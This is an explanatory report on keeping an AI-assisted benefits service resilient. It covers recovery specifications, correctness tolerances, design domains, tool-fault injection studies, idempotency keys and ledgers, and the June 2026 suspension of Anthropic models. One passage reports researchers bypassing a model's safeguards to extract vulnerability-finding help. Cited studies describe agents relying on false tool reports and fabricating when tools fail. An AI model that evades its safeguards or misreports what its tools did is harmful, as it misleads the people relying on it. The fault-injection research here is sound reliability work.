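Suppose φ is "every new application reaches either the assistant or a caseworker". After a failure, the office must restore φ within α = 4 hours and then keep it true for at least β = 30 days. The office's website fails and stops passing applications on. A technician repairs it in 3 hours, but it fails again 12 days later. The recovery margin is 4 − 3 = +1 hour and the durability margin is 12 − 30 = −18 days. The office has therefore failed on durability, which it would miss if it recorded only repair times.

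The spare hour can't make up for the missing 18 days. Chen and colleagues rank any pair with two positive margins above any pair with a negative one, however large the other margin is. In one of their simulations, a delivery drone took 4.2 seconds to recover, against a limit of 4, and then met its condition for 69 seconds when it needed only 4. Its margins were −0.2 and +65.05, so it failed because of the first. Anyone who considers a 0.2-second overrun acceptable should set a longer limit.

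Their formula also judges only the first recovery. Suppose the website returns after one hour, fails again half an hour later, and comes back for good at three hours. It fails their test because the first recovery didn't last long enough. It would satisfy a more common formula, F[0, α] G[0, β) φ, which requires only that a lasting recovery begin at some point within α. The stricter formula seems right for an applicant who has lost a half-finished form twice. It would be harsh on technicians who briefly switch the site on to check a repair, and an office that wants to permit this should make it part of φ.

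Durability is slow to test, because the test has to last at least as long as β. Chen and colleagues' drone never broke its height limit during a 130-second flight. When they required the limit to hold for another 4 seconds from every moment of the flight, the drone's worst durability margin was still −4, because the record had no time left at the last moment. Similarly, a two-day exercise can show that the office recovered, but not that the recovery would last 30 days.

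Fast recovery and lasting recovery can also conflict. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that steers sharply back into its lane, overshoots and leaves it again, while one that steers more gently takes longer to return but stays. When the office loses its model, it might connect an untried replacement within the hour or spend two days checking one first. Writing down α and β lets it make part of that choice before anyone is under pressure.

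### The largest disturbance a service can take

The margins describe how well a recovery went but not how serious the event was. A margin of +1 hour might follow a trivial fault or a disaster. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, instead fix the specification and ask how large a disturbance can become before the system breaks it. They define resilience as that size:

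g = the largest ε for which the system meets the specification whatever disturbances of size ε or less occur

Strictly, g is the least upper bound of such values. One example is a building with nine rooms. The rooms start at 24 to 25 °C and must be between 21 and 22 °C after exactly three time steps, staying between 20.5 and 25 °C on the way. The calculation assumes an outdoor temperature of 0 °C and shows that the building meets the specification if the true temperature is within 2.23 °C of that.

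The office's queue calculation gives a result of the same type. The specification is a decision within five working days, and the size of the disturbance is the length of the outage. The longest outage the office can withstand, in whole days, is seven with all its staff and five with half of them. Managers can compare seven days with outages they have experienced, which is harder to do with quality-days.

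Saoud and colleagues prove that when a specification combines several conditions, the system's resilience equals its lowest resilience for any one of them. If the office can meet its deadline through a seven-day outage, but tired caseworkers make too many mistakes after four days, its resilience is four days.

This definition requires a disturbance whose size can be measured, and a new law on appeals has no obvious size. It also requires a mathematical model of the system. For a car following another car, one method gave a resilience of 0.0042 and a less cautious method gave 0.0121, so the figure depends partly on the method. For an electric motor, Saoud and colleagues used random samples, so their answer holds only with 99% confidence. Some of the runs they simulated within the calculated limit still missed the target.

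Nobody has equations that predict how a language model will respond to an unusual application. For the benefits office, the largest disturbance is therefore a poor measure for the assistant's answers, though it is a good one for queues, staff and suppliers.

### Tolerances for wrong answers

Britain's financial regulators require firms to set a limit on the disruption they will accept to each important service. Firms usually express this limit, called an impact tolerance, as a length of time, such as two days without payments. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that for AI, a time limit misses the most important failure, silent degradation, in which a system still answers on time but is wrong more and more often.

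Shelby gives the example of a model that scores credit applications. The firm gradually moves into a new group of customers, and the model's scores fit them badly. Every application still gets a score within the time limit, so the monitoring shows a healthy service and nobody records a breach. A supplier can cause the same problem by changing the underlying model. Engineers of large computer systems have long known that a component can work badly without stopping. They call this grey failure, and Shelby considers it normal for AI.

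He wants firms to set a tolerance for correctness as well as for downtime, deciding in advance how wrong a model must be to count as having failed. They would monitor incoming data for changes, test the model on "canary" cases with known answers, and switch to a fallback when correctness drops below the threshold. A firm should be able to notice the decline before its customers or its regulator do.

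Canary cases are good for detecting a changed model but less useful when the applicants change, because the canary cases stay the same. To notice that more people now live on irregular income and get wrong decisions, the office would need caseworkers to decide a random sample of recent cases again without seeing the assistant's drafts.

The size of the sample determines how long a decline can go unnoticed. Suppose 2% of decisions are normally wrong, and the office treats six or more wrong decisions in a weekly sample of 100 as a failure. If the error rate stays at 2%, the office will get a false alarm about once in 65 weeks. If the rate rises to 6%, the office has a 56% chance of noticing in the first week and an 81% chance of noticing by the end of the second. By then, the assistant will have made about 400 more wrong decisions than usual. If the office checked 100 decisions every day, it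 would have the same 81% chance of noticing within two days, after about 80 extra wrong decisions. But staff can decide only 300 cases a day by hand, and the checks would take up a third of that capacity.

These delays count towards the recovery time. If quality fell on Monday and nobody noticed until Thursday, three days of the recovery time have already passed. A recovery limit of four hours is reasonable for an outage, which people notice at once, but the office could not meet it for a drop in correctness if it checks only a weekly sample.

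Shelby admits that monitoring is much harder when a firm uses someone else's model through an outside interface, because the firm can't inspect the model, whose version may change without notice. Sampling finished decisions still works, though it doesn't reveal the cause of a decline. He supports his proposals with invented examples rather than trials at real firms, so there is little evidence yet about how often such tolerances would catch a decline. The argument that a tolerance for downtime alone would miss a decline is convincing even without trials.

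### Specifying the effect and not the cause

A resilience requirement is much easier to test if it says the office must keep working when "the model is unavailable for any reason" than if it lists causes, such as the supplier's bankruptcy, a cyberattack or an export ban. A technician can block access to the model in a minute but can't stage a bankruptcy. A list of causes also soon goes out of date, and after an incident people can argue about whether the list covered it. Strzoda and colleagues take the same approach to measurement, which they call threat-agnostic. They measure how far performance falls and for how long, whatever the cause.

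The office could cover much of its deployment path with a few effects of this kind:

- The model does not answer.
- The model answers, but more of its decisions are wrong.
- A tool returns wrong or missing data.
- More than 1,000 applications arrive in a day.
- Fewer caseworkers are available than the plan assumes.

The cause still matters if it also removes the fallback. If the office's own network is down, the office can't reach the second supplier either. A law against sending case data to outside companies would rule out both suppliers. A requirement that specifies effects should also state what the office assumes will still be working.

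*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on the safe use of AI agents, builds its safeguards from paired statements like this. Each layer of the system guarantees something on the assumption that another layer has met its own guarantee. The office could write that it will meet its deadline without the usual model, assuming its website, case files and second supplier are working. A list of causes can help check these assumptions. For example, the PHP flaws of October 2026 could have taken the website offline, so the office needs a separate requirement for receiving applications without it.

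### Where the promise applies

No requirement can hold under all conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which it is meant to work and has been shown to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where the conditions include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation, so testers should at least cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

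A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary, because its maker sells it for almost any task. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes its risks impossible to assess as a whole. She compares it with aviation, where authorities approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors would describe each use by its field, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the parts of the system where harm could arise, the assets at stake, and characteristics the law often protects, such as age, disability and language. By this reasoning, the benefits office can't rely on its supplier's general safety tests.

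*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It identifies 52 candidate uses in finance, from lending to insurance, and describes the domain of each by its data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure, among other things. Where several agents work together, the domain also covers the messages, tasks and credentials they pass to each other. An agent should be able to recognise a request outside its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate, as its profile specifies.

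For the benefits assistant, the domain might be applications for housing support, on the current form, in English, from people with wages or a pension, processed by the model version that the office tested. Anything else goes to a caseworker. Since staff can decide 300 cases a day, at most 30% of the 1,000 daily applications can fall outside the domain. If 20% of applicants are self-employed, excluding them from the domain uses 200 of those 300 decisions. A narrower domain is easier to test, but it leaves staff less time to check samples or clear a queue.

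The office also has to notice when a request falls outside the assistant's domain. An old form is easy to recognise, but an unusual request in a free-text box may not be. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) investigates whether a language model's internal activity can be used to tell requests within its scope from those outside it, without labelled examples of out-of-scope requests. This could help an office that hosts its own model. An office that rents a model through an interface usually can't see this activity and would have to rely on checking the form and the assistant's output.

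Experts usually write the domain early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues that this gets harder as systems become more complex, and proposes deriving the domain from data so that developers can update it as new data arrive. The data might show the office that the assistant does badly when an applicant has both a new job and a new address, a combination the experts had not listed. But performance data cannot establish what the assistant is permitted to do. The three-layer position paper gives the example of a robot that could cross a crowded hospital corridor but is forbidden to by hospital policy at certain hours. Similarly, benefits law might require a person to decide some cases, however well the assistant handles them.

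*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* treats every later guarantee as void once a system operates outside its domain. The system should then enter a "minimal risk condition", a safe state its designers planned in advance. A car might pull over and stop. The assistant might stop writing to case files and pass every application to staff. After a little over seven days in this state, the office would start to miss its deadline, so the assistant's safe state needs a time limit.

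### A complete requirement

The office can now write a requirement that covers the loss of its model. The limits in this example are invented but consistent with the office's capacity.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Service | A correct decision on every housing support application within five working days |
| Measure | Undecided applications at the end of each day, and wrong decisions in a random weekly sample of 100 |
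| Disturbance | The usual model becomes unavailable without notice, for any reason and for any length of time, while half the caseworkers are away |
| Assumptions | The website, the case files and the second supplier are working, and applications are within the design domain |
| Limit | At most 3,000 undecided applications, and at most five wrong decisions in any sample |
| Recovery time | Caseworkers start deciding cases by hand within 4 hours. The office returns to 1,000 decisions a day within three working days and stays there for at least 30 days. It clears the queue within another 25 working days |
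| Test | Once a year, technicians block the usual model without warning, and the office works without it until the 30 days are over. Every three months, the replacement model processes 300 past applications and must not record a single refusal without a caseworker's approval |
| Owner | The head of the benefits service, who can move staff and pay the second supplier |

With half the caseworkers away, staff decide 150 cases a day and the queue grows by 850 a day. After three days it reaches 2,550, which is within the limit. If the same staff then keep deciding 150 cases a day alongside the replacement model, they clear the queue in 17 working days. If the second supplier took four days, the queue would reach 3,400, which is over the limit.

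"For any reason" includes the office's own decision to withdraw the model. If a weekly sample contains six wrong decisions, the office can stop using the model and treat this as an outage, so the same fallback covers silent degradation. The 4 hours would then start when the model is withdrawn, so the office needs a separate limit on how long a decline may go unnoticed.

The annual test delays real applicants by two or three days. They would still get decisions before the deadline, but some need the money sooner, and the owner should take responsibility for choosing to delay them. Caseworkers could reasonably be allowed to take urgent cases first and to end the test early if the queue approaches 3,000.

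An office could meet every line of this table and still do harm. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, because a system can hurt people while meeting its specification. Under the table, the office may make five wrong decisions in each sample, and all five might affect disabled applicants. The office would have to count errors separately for each group to find out.

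### What a passed test establishes

Suppose the replacement model processes 300 past applications and never records a refusal without approval. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 300 passes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.99%, so the office can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 applications a day, that could still mean as many as ten unapproved refusals daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without a failure.

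Test cases can easily lose their independence. Three hundred slightly reworded copies of one application are closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones. If technicians adjust the system until it passes and then test it on the same 300 cases, a second perfect score means little, so they should draw new cases for each test. Passing a case once also does not guarantee passing it again because, as Shelby notes, identical inputs may not produce identical outputs.

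The 1% limit is also an average over the mix of cases in the test. Khlaaf stresses that software failures, unlike failures from wear, are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and do not occur at random. A 1% failure rate might therefore mean that the system fails every time on one rare type of application. If 5% of applications come from people acting for a disabled relative, the 300 test cases will include about 15 of these. Even if all 15 pass, that shows only that the failure rate for this group is below about 18%.

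The result holds for the model version, instructions and tools that the office tested, and for applications like those in the sample. It does not cover applications outside the design domain or an attacker who searches for an input that makes the system fail. After the supplier updates the model, the office has to repeat the test from the start.

Exercises that simulate a whole outage are much too rare for this kind of statistics. Ten years of successful annual exercises would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if nothing about the office had changed in that time. The case for the fallback therefore has to rest mostly on the queue calculation and on evidence for each of its assumptions, such as how many cases a caseworker decides in a day. An exercise is a good way to collect that evidence. If staff who haven't worked without the assistant for a year decide 200 cases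 a day between them instead of the planned 300, a week of the exercise is enough to show that the plan is wrong.

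## What happens when an AI agent's tools fail, and what helps it recover?

The benefits assistant can fail even when its model works perfectly, because it reads and changes case files only through tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names it and gives its inputs, such as "look up income" and an applicant's number. Ordinary software outside the model runs the tool and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. If a reply is wrong or missing, the model continues with wrong or incomplete information about the case.

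### How a tool call fails

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such requests and replies. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, sort the failures a client can see into wrong content and wrong timing. For the income lookup, they might look like this:

- Explicit error: the tool replies that access is denied or that the database is down.
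- Wrong but well-formed answer: the tool returns another applicant's income, in the usual format.
- Malformed answer: the tool returns text where the assistant expects a number, which a simple format check can catch.
- Delay: the correct reply arrives half a minute late.
- Silence: no reply ever arrives.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as its type. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, soon goes away by itself, so the agent can get past it by trying again. A permanent fault, such as an expired password, recurs on every call until somebody fixes the cause, and retrying only wastes time. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, perhaps whenever the database is busy, so a retry may seem to have solved a problem that later returns. The agent often can't tell from the error message which kind of fault it has hit.

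### A fault mix taken from real reports

Researchers study recovery by fault injection, causing failures on purpose and observing the response. They usually invent the mix of faults, but Iannillo and colleagues based theirs on what users and developers had reported. They collected discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 of these discussions. Of the 13,824 failures they could use, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed answers, and 10% were delays or missing responses. About 91% were permanent, 8% intermittent and less than 1% transient.

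Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies according to this mix. They gave 25 tasks to two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, the software that passes requests and replies between a model and its tools. Each pairing of model and framework attempted every task three times under each of three conditions: with a direct connection, with the injector switched on but idle, and with faults. This made 1,350 runs in total. Another model graded the results out of 10.

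With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who counted only finished runs would have seen a slight decline while the quality of the work fell by more than half.

The larger model was no better than the smaller one at tolerating faults. It kept no larger share of its normal score, and it finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, while the smaller model finished 95.6%. Chance could explain that gap, and about half of it was also present in runs without faults. The data also can't rule out a modest benefit from size.

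The choice of framework may matter more, although the evidence is weak. Agents in the LangChain framework lost somewhat less quality than agents in the other frameworks. But the comparison is uneven, because agents in one of the other frameworks made many more tool calls and so encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain.

In the reasoning records that Iannillo and colleagues examined, agents treated every failure as if it might be temporary. They changed an input slightly and tried again, in one run 12 times in a row. No agent in these records correctly worked out that a fault was permanent.

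They describe the mix as a stress test, because people are more likely to report persistent faults than ones that disappear. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that actually occurred were transient or intermittent, so the results hardly apply to temporary network problems. Both models come from the same family, and much stronger models now exist.

The fall to 3.23 also partly measures how much the tasks depended on tools, because a permanent fault usually affected every later tool call in a run and so made many tasks impossible. One agent told the user that it couldn't search the map and offered to try another way, and it scored 0. Another converted units from memory without calling the conversion tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. But a benefits office should prefer an assistant that admits it can't look up an income to one that guesses.

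### Passing faults and retries

Agents do far better when the fault is brief. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, over 1,280 runs. In tests of individual fault types, faults affected roughly a sixth of tool calls, and a retry could clear many of them. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs in which the only faults were timeouts (no reply within the time allowed). The number fell to 75 of 80 when tools instead returned messages to slow down, because some agents gave up when they should have waited.

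Gupta also compared a simple agent with one that reviews its own mistakes before trying again. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the self-reviewing agent from 35 of 52. That difference could easily be chance, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also found that self-review alone does not make recovery reliable. It proposes a separate monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools actually returned.

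Software can also retry without involving the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists the ways common frameworks handle failed tools. LangChain offers a component that retries them automatically, while a Google plug-in prompts the model to reflect on the failure and retries up to three times. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested retries on the weakest of their five agents, which used Llama 3.3. Retries raised its success rate from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10 on both timeouts and refused permissions, and from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 on server errors.

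These results overstate how much retries help, because the test altered only one reply and the repeated call reached a working tool. In real use, a call refused for lack of permission would usually be refused again. Retries made almost no difference when the tool returned outdated, contradictory or irrelevant information, because such a reply looks like a success and doesn't trigger a retry. On outdated figures, for example, the agent passed 4 of 10 cases without retries and 3 of 10 with them.

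### Wrong answers that look right

This gap between obvious and hidden faults appears in other experiments. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected one fault at a time into an established test of tool use and found that the results depended more on whether the agent could see the fault than on the type of fault.

The same problem arises when agents pass work to each other. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When a message handing over evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, every failure gave an immediate sign. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of failures gave none. If one agent in the benefits office collected three payslips but passed only two to the agent that drafts decisions,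 the message would look complete.

Zhou and colleagues found that changing the workflow helped much more than changing the model. In a simple chain of agents, 3.3% of disrupted runs succeeded, compared with 53.0% when the workflow also sent the evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. In a matched comparison, switching to this workflow recovered 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models recovered at most 4.5%. The faults usually did not affect the direct route, so the benefit came from having an intact second copy of the evidence. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every route, all 18 runs failed.

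A tool can also report success when it has changed nothing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected four kinds of fault, including this one, in a total of 1,191 runs. For example, an agent asks an airline's system to change a booking, and the system confirms the change but leaves the booking as it was. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs in the paper's main analysis of this fault.

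In most of the 101 runs, the agent had not seen any contrary evidence when it relied on the report. It never saw the unchanged booking in 57 runs, and in another 27 it saw the booking only after relying on the report. Only the remaining 17 runs could show an agent disregarding what it had already seen. He et al. argue that anyone who reports a fault-injection test should also give the number of runs in which the agent had already seen the evidence. This is a good recommendation because the two failures need different remedies. An agent that never checks needs a reason to check, while one that ignores what it finds needs better judgement or a rule that overrides it.

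Some agents check much more often than others. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the real booking in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. The interface also affects whether agents check. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking, the number relying on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. Telling the benefits assistant to reread a case file after each change is therefore a simple precaution.

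It isn't a complete one, since 14 of the 17 agents that saw the unchanged booking first still repeated the false report at the end. Of the 27 that saw the booking too late, 26 stopped repeating the report. He and colleagues distinguish this kind of correction from repair, which means undoing the effects. If the assistant tells an applicant that a payment is on its way and later corrects itself, somebody still has to arrange the payment.

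### A payment with no reply

When a tool's reply is lost, the assistant can't tell whether its action went through. Suppose a caseworker approves a payment of 400, and the assistant calls a tool that records it in the case file. A separate system pays every recorded amount overnight. The tool records the payment, but the connection drops before its reply gets back, and the assistant receives only a timeout. If it tries again, the file may contain two payments, and the applicant would then receive 800. But the same timeout could also mean that the request never arrived, in which case giving up would leave the applicant with nothing.

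Before retrying a failed tool call, an agent can check whether the change it requested has already happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a check that reports whether the change has happened, has not happened, or cannot yet be determined. The third result is necessary because a new entry can take time to appear in a search. The check must also cover the entry's details, since a payment entry with no amount would pass a test that looked only for an entry. In a small simulation with one model, combining these checks with request identifiers reduced duplicate actions.

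In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models over 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing and email. When a service's reply was lost, the strongest models almost always first checked whether the action had gone through. They repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models.

Looking doesn't help if the request is still on its way. The assistant finds no payment, sends a new request, and then the original arrives as well. In these cases even the strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. Li proves that better reasoning can't solve this. Let T be the longest the assistant would take to send a second request if the original were truly lost, and let λ be the time a new entry takes to become visible. If the original takes effect after a delay

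δ > T + λ

then everything the assistant sees before it retries is the same as if the original had been lost. Any rule that makes it pay the applicant when the original was lost will also make it pay twice when the original was late.

The assistant could avoid this by waiting if it knew the longest possible delay. If a request can take at most 10 minutes to arrive and new entries appear within 2 minutes, it can wait 12 minutes, check for the entry, and safely retry if it finds none. Li notes that few services publish such a limit. When delays were occasionally very long, even waiting an hour per task worked less well than giving each request an identifier.

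### Identifiers that prevent duplicates

An idempotency key is an identifier that an AI agent attaches to a request and reuses whenever it repeats that request. The receiving system carries out at most one request with each key and answers any repeat with the original result. If a payment request gets no reply, the agent can resend it until one arrives without paying twice, even if the original was only delayed.

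When Li made every write operation accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried. Software should therefore create and attach the key instead of relying on the model to do so.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. If the software recalculates this key for a retry an hour later, the rounded time may have changed, and the system will then treat the retry as a new payment. If the software rounds times too coarsely, it could treat two genuine payments of 400 as one. The office would do better to build the key from the case number, the decision and the payment period, which don't change between attempts.

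Keys work only if the receiving system supports them, and an old case-file system may not. A conditional update can sometimes serve the same purpose. The office could let the assistant change a payment's status to "recorded" only if the status is currently "approved", so a second identical request would fail.

### Ledgers and reconciliation

A key stops the applicant being paid twice but doesn't show the office whether it has paid her. If the assistant's software crashes after sending the request, it may restart with no record of it. A durable action ledger, a list that survives a crash, solves part of this. The software enters each action in the ledger before calling the tool, marks it as in progress, and marks it complete once it has confirmation.

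After a crash, an unfinished entry means that the payment may have gone through. The software then has to check the case-file system for it, a step called reconciliation. If the payment is there, the software marks the entry complete. If it is definitely not there, the software can send the request again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the entry stays open and a caseworker should look at it.

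Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built software with all these safeguards and compared it with simpler versions under ten kinds of injected fault. The 7,513 trials ran on both Windows and Linux and reused 96 stored model responses, so every version received the same requests. In 200 matched pairs involving a crash or a repeated request, the full design never repeated an action, while each of three simpler designs repeated one in 117.

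Removing safeguards from the full design showed what some of them contributed:

| Design | Repeated actions | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0 of 200 | Nothing in these tests |
| No ledger | 0 of 300 | All 170 completed actions it was tested on lacked a final record, and it recovered in 200 of 300 trials, against 300 for the full design |
| No reconciliation | 0 of 200 | After all 100 crashes that followed an action, the software could not tell whether the action had happened |

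The last two designs would both pass a test that counted only duplicate payments. Without reconciliation, the office would have paid each applicant once but could not have answered an applicant who called to ask about their payment. Xu's title refers to this difference. The "no ledger" version removed several related features at once, so its results don't show which of them the office could do without.

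The full design's safety features slowed the software to about one-seventh of the speed of the least protected version. It completed 3.0 actions a second against 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 against 318.8 on Linux. Durable logging and authorisation alone roughly halved the speed. Refusing any action without valid authority did not measurably slow the software, and it blocked all 100 unauthorised actions that the least protected version allowed.

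The slowdown would hardly matter to the benefits office. If each of its 1,000 daily cases needed ten changes to the file, the slower machine would take about 56 minutes to make all 10,000. The slowdown would matter much more to a company that processes thousands of card payments a second.

A more awkward drawback of the full ledger design is that an action can stay unresolved when its supporting evidence fails to save. The design marks an action complete only if that evidence, which an auditor may also want later, has been saved. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 trials ended with the action unresolved. The office should decide beforehand whether to stop payments in that situation or continue them with a caseworker checking each one.

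Xu's results come from one person's software, running on one machine against a test system that honoured the keys. The trials drew on only 24 invented cases, so 0 of 200 is weaker evidence than 200 successes on unrelated cases would be. The same pattern seems likely elsewhere, though, because software that keeps no record of an action can't detect that it left the action unfinished.

### Safeguards with measured support

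Idempotency keys have the strongest support. Li's tests covered many models, three commercial or open agent frameworks and a minimal one, and a proof shows why keys work where checking alone cannot. When software attached keys to every write, 99% of runs completed each required action exactly once. Without keys on every write, only 87% did, even with a perfect source of information about unfinished requests, because networks sometimes deliver a request twice and the agent sees nothing unusual.

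Good evidence supports automatic retries for brief faults, but only where repeating the call is harmless. For example, the assistant can look up an income five times without changing anything. For actions that do change something, Li found that retries hidden from the model cut the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. The benefits office should therefore turn on automatic retries for tools that only read data, and wait to turn them on for tools that write data until those tools accept keys. It should also limit the number of attempts, since retrying won't fix a permanent fault.

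Checking what a tool has done helps with different failures than resending messages does. Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on 106 failed runs. Resending messages while suppressing duplicates rescued 67.9% of the runs, and checking evidence and fetching it again when it looked incomplete rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. In fault-free runs, fetching evidence again only when a check failed used 13% to 15% fewer web requests than always fetching it again.

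Xu's single controlled study supports ledgers and reconciliation, but there is more evidence for keys. Ledgers and reconciliation are still worth building for payments, because they would cost an office of this size little and a caseworker would otherwise have to investigate every crash by hand.

There is little evidence that a larger model or an extra self-review step makes an agent more tolerant of faults in general. Better models do check more carefully after a lost reply, as Li's results show, but that is a narrower benefit. Agents are least protected against a plausible wrong answer from the only available source. If the income database returns another applicant's earnings, the call succeeds on the first attempt, the ledger records it correctly, and reading the database again returns the same figure. The office would have to compare the figure with an independent source, such as a payslip,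 or rely on caseworkers to catch the mistake when they recheck a random sample of decisions.

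## Can another model or human staff take over when an AI service is lost?

Retries, keys and ledgers only help while the assistant has a model to run. If the supplier withdraws the model, the office has to use its own caseworkers or another company's model to decide cases. The office has too few caseworkers to handle the cases alone for long, and a second model may make many of the same mistakes as the first.

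### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic received an order from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

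The export control order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government cited national security. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says the company did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough. The report also says that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen showed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It later tested several weaker models, including a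 rival's, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The public evidence doesn't show who was right, but customers would have lost the models just as suddenly either way.

Many of those customers were security teams. More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government first let a select group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June,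 and Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, and Anthropic gave them no date.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the filter blocks. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in early June would therefore have had to test it again in July. The commerce secretary also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

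A benefits office would probably have avoided this disruption, because few public bodies would move their casework to a three-day-old model. The older model it had already tested would have kept running. Keeping an older model ready is an easy precaution, but it only works if the order covers a specific model rather than everything a company makes. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, as Kahn notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), so an agency that obeyed could not have switched to Opus 4.8.

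### How replaceable is the assistant?

Shelby suggests sorting every use of AI by two properties. Criticality is how much an important service depends on it. Substitutability describes what the organisation could do without it, and has three classes:

- Substitutable: the organisation could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- Degradable: the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for example by hand, and stay within its impact tolerance.
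- Irreducible: no workable fallback exists, so the service stops when the AI does.

He combines the two properties into four tiers. Tier 1 is for critical uses with no fallback, and he wants the board to know about these and engineers to work on making them replaceable. Tier 2 is for critical uses with a fallback, which the organisation has to rehearse. Tier 3 is for unimportant uses with no fallback, which can become important without anyone deciding that they should. Tier 4 is for unimportant uses that are easy to replace, and these need only ordinary monitoring.

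The benefits assistant is clearly critical, but its tier depends on how long an outage lasts. Staff deciding 300 cases a day by hand can keep the office within its deadline for only seven working days. In an outage that short, the assistant looks degradable, which would put it in tier 2 with Shelby's example of a customer-service chatbot backed by a staffed contact centre. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 working days, from Monday 15 June to Tuesday 30 June. An assistant that depended on it would, in effect, have moved from tier 2 to tier 1 after the seventh.

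The three classes don't record this limit. Shelby proposes a numerical score for the time and effort of substitution as future work, but the office could simply write "degradable for seven working days" in its register. Managers could also check that entry when they want to cut staff. Shelby warns that the main danger to his chatbot's fallback is the temptation to shrink the contact centre because the chatbot is doing well.

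He is most critical of fallbacks that exist only in documents. Organisations often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but he counts it only if enough people are available, can still do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the use as irreducible, regardless of what is recorded in the register.

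### How long caseworkers can keep up

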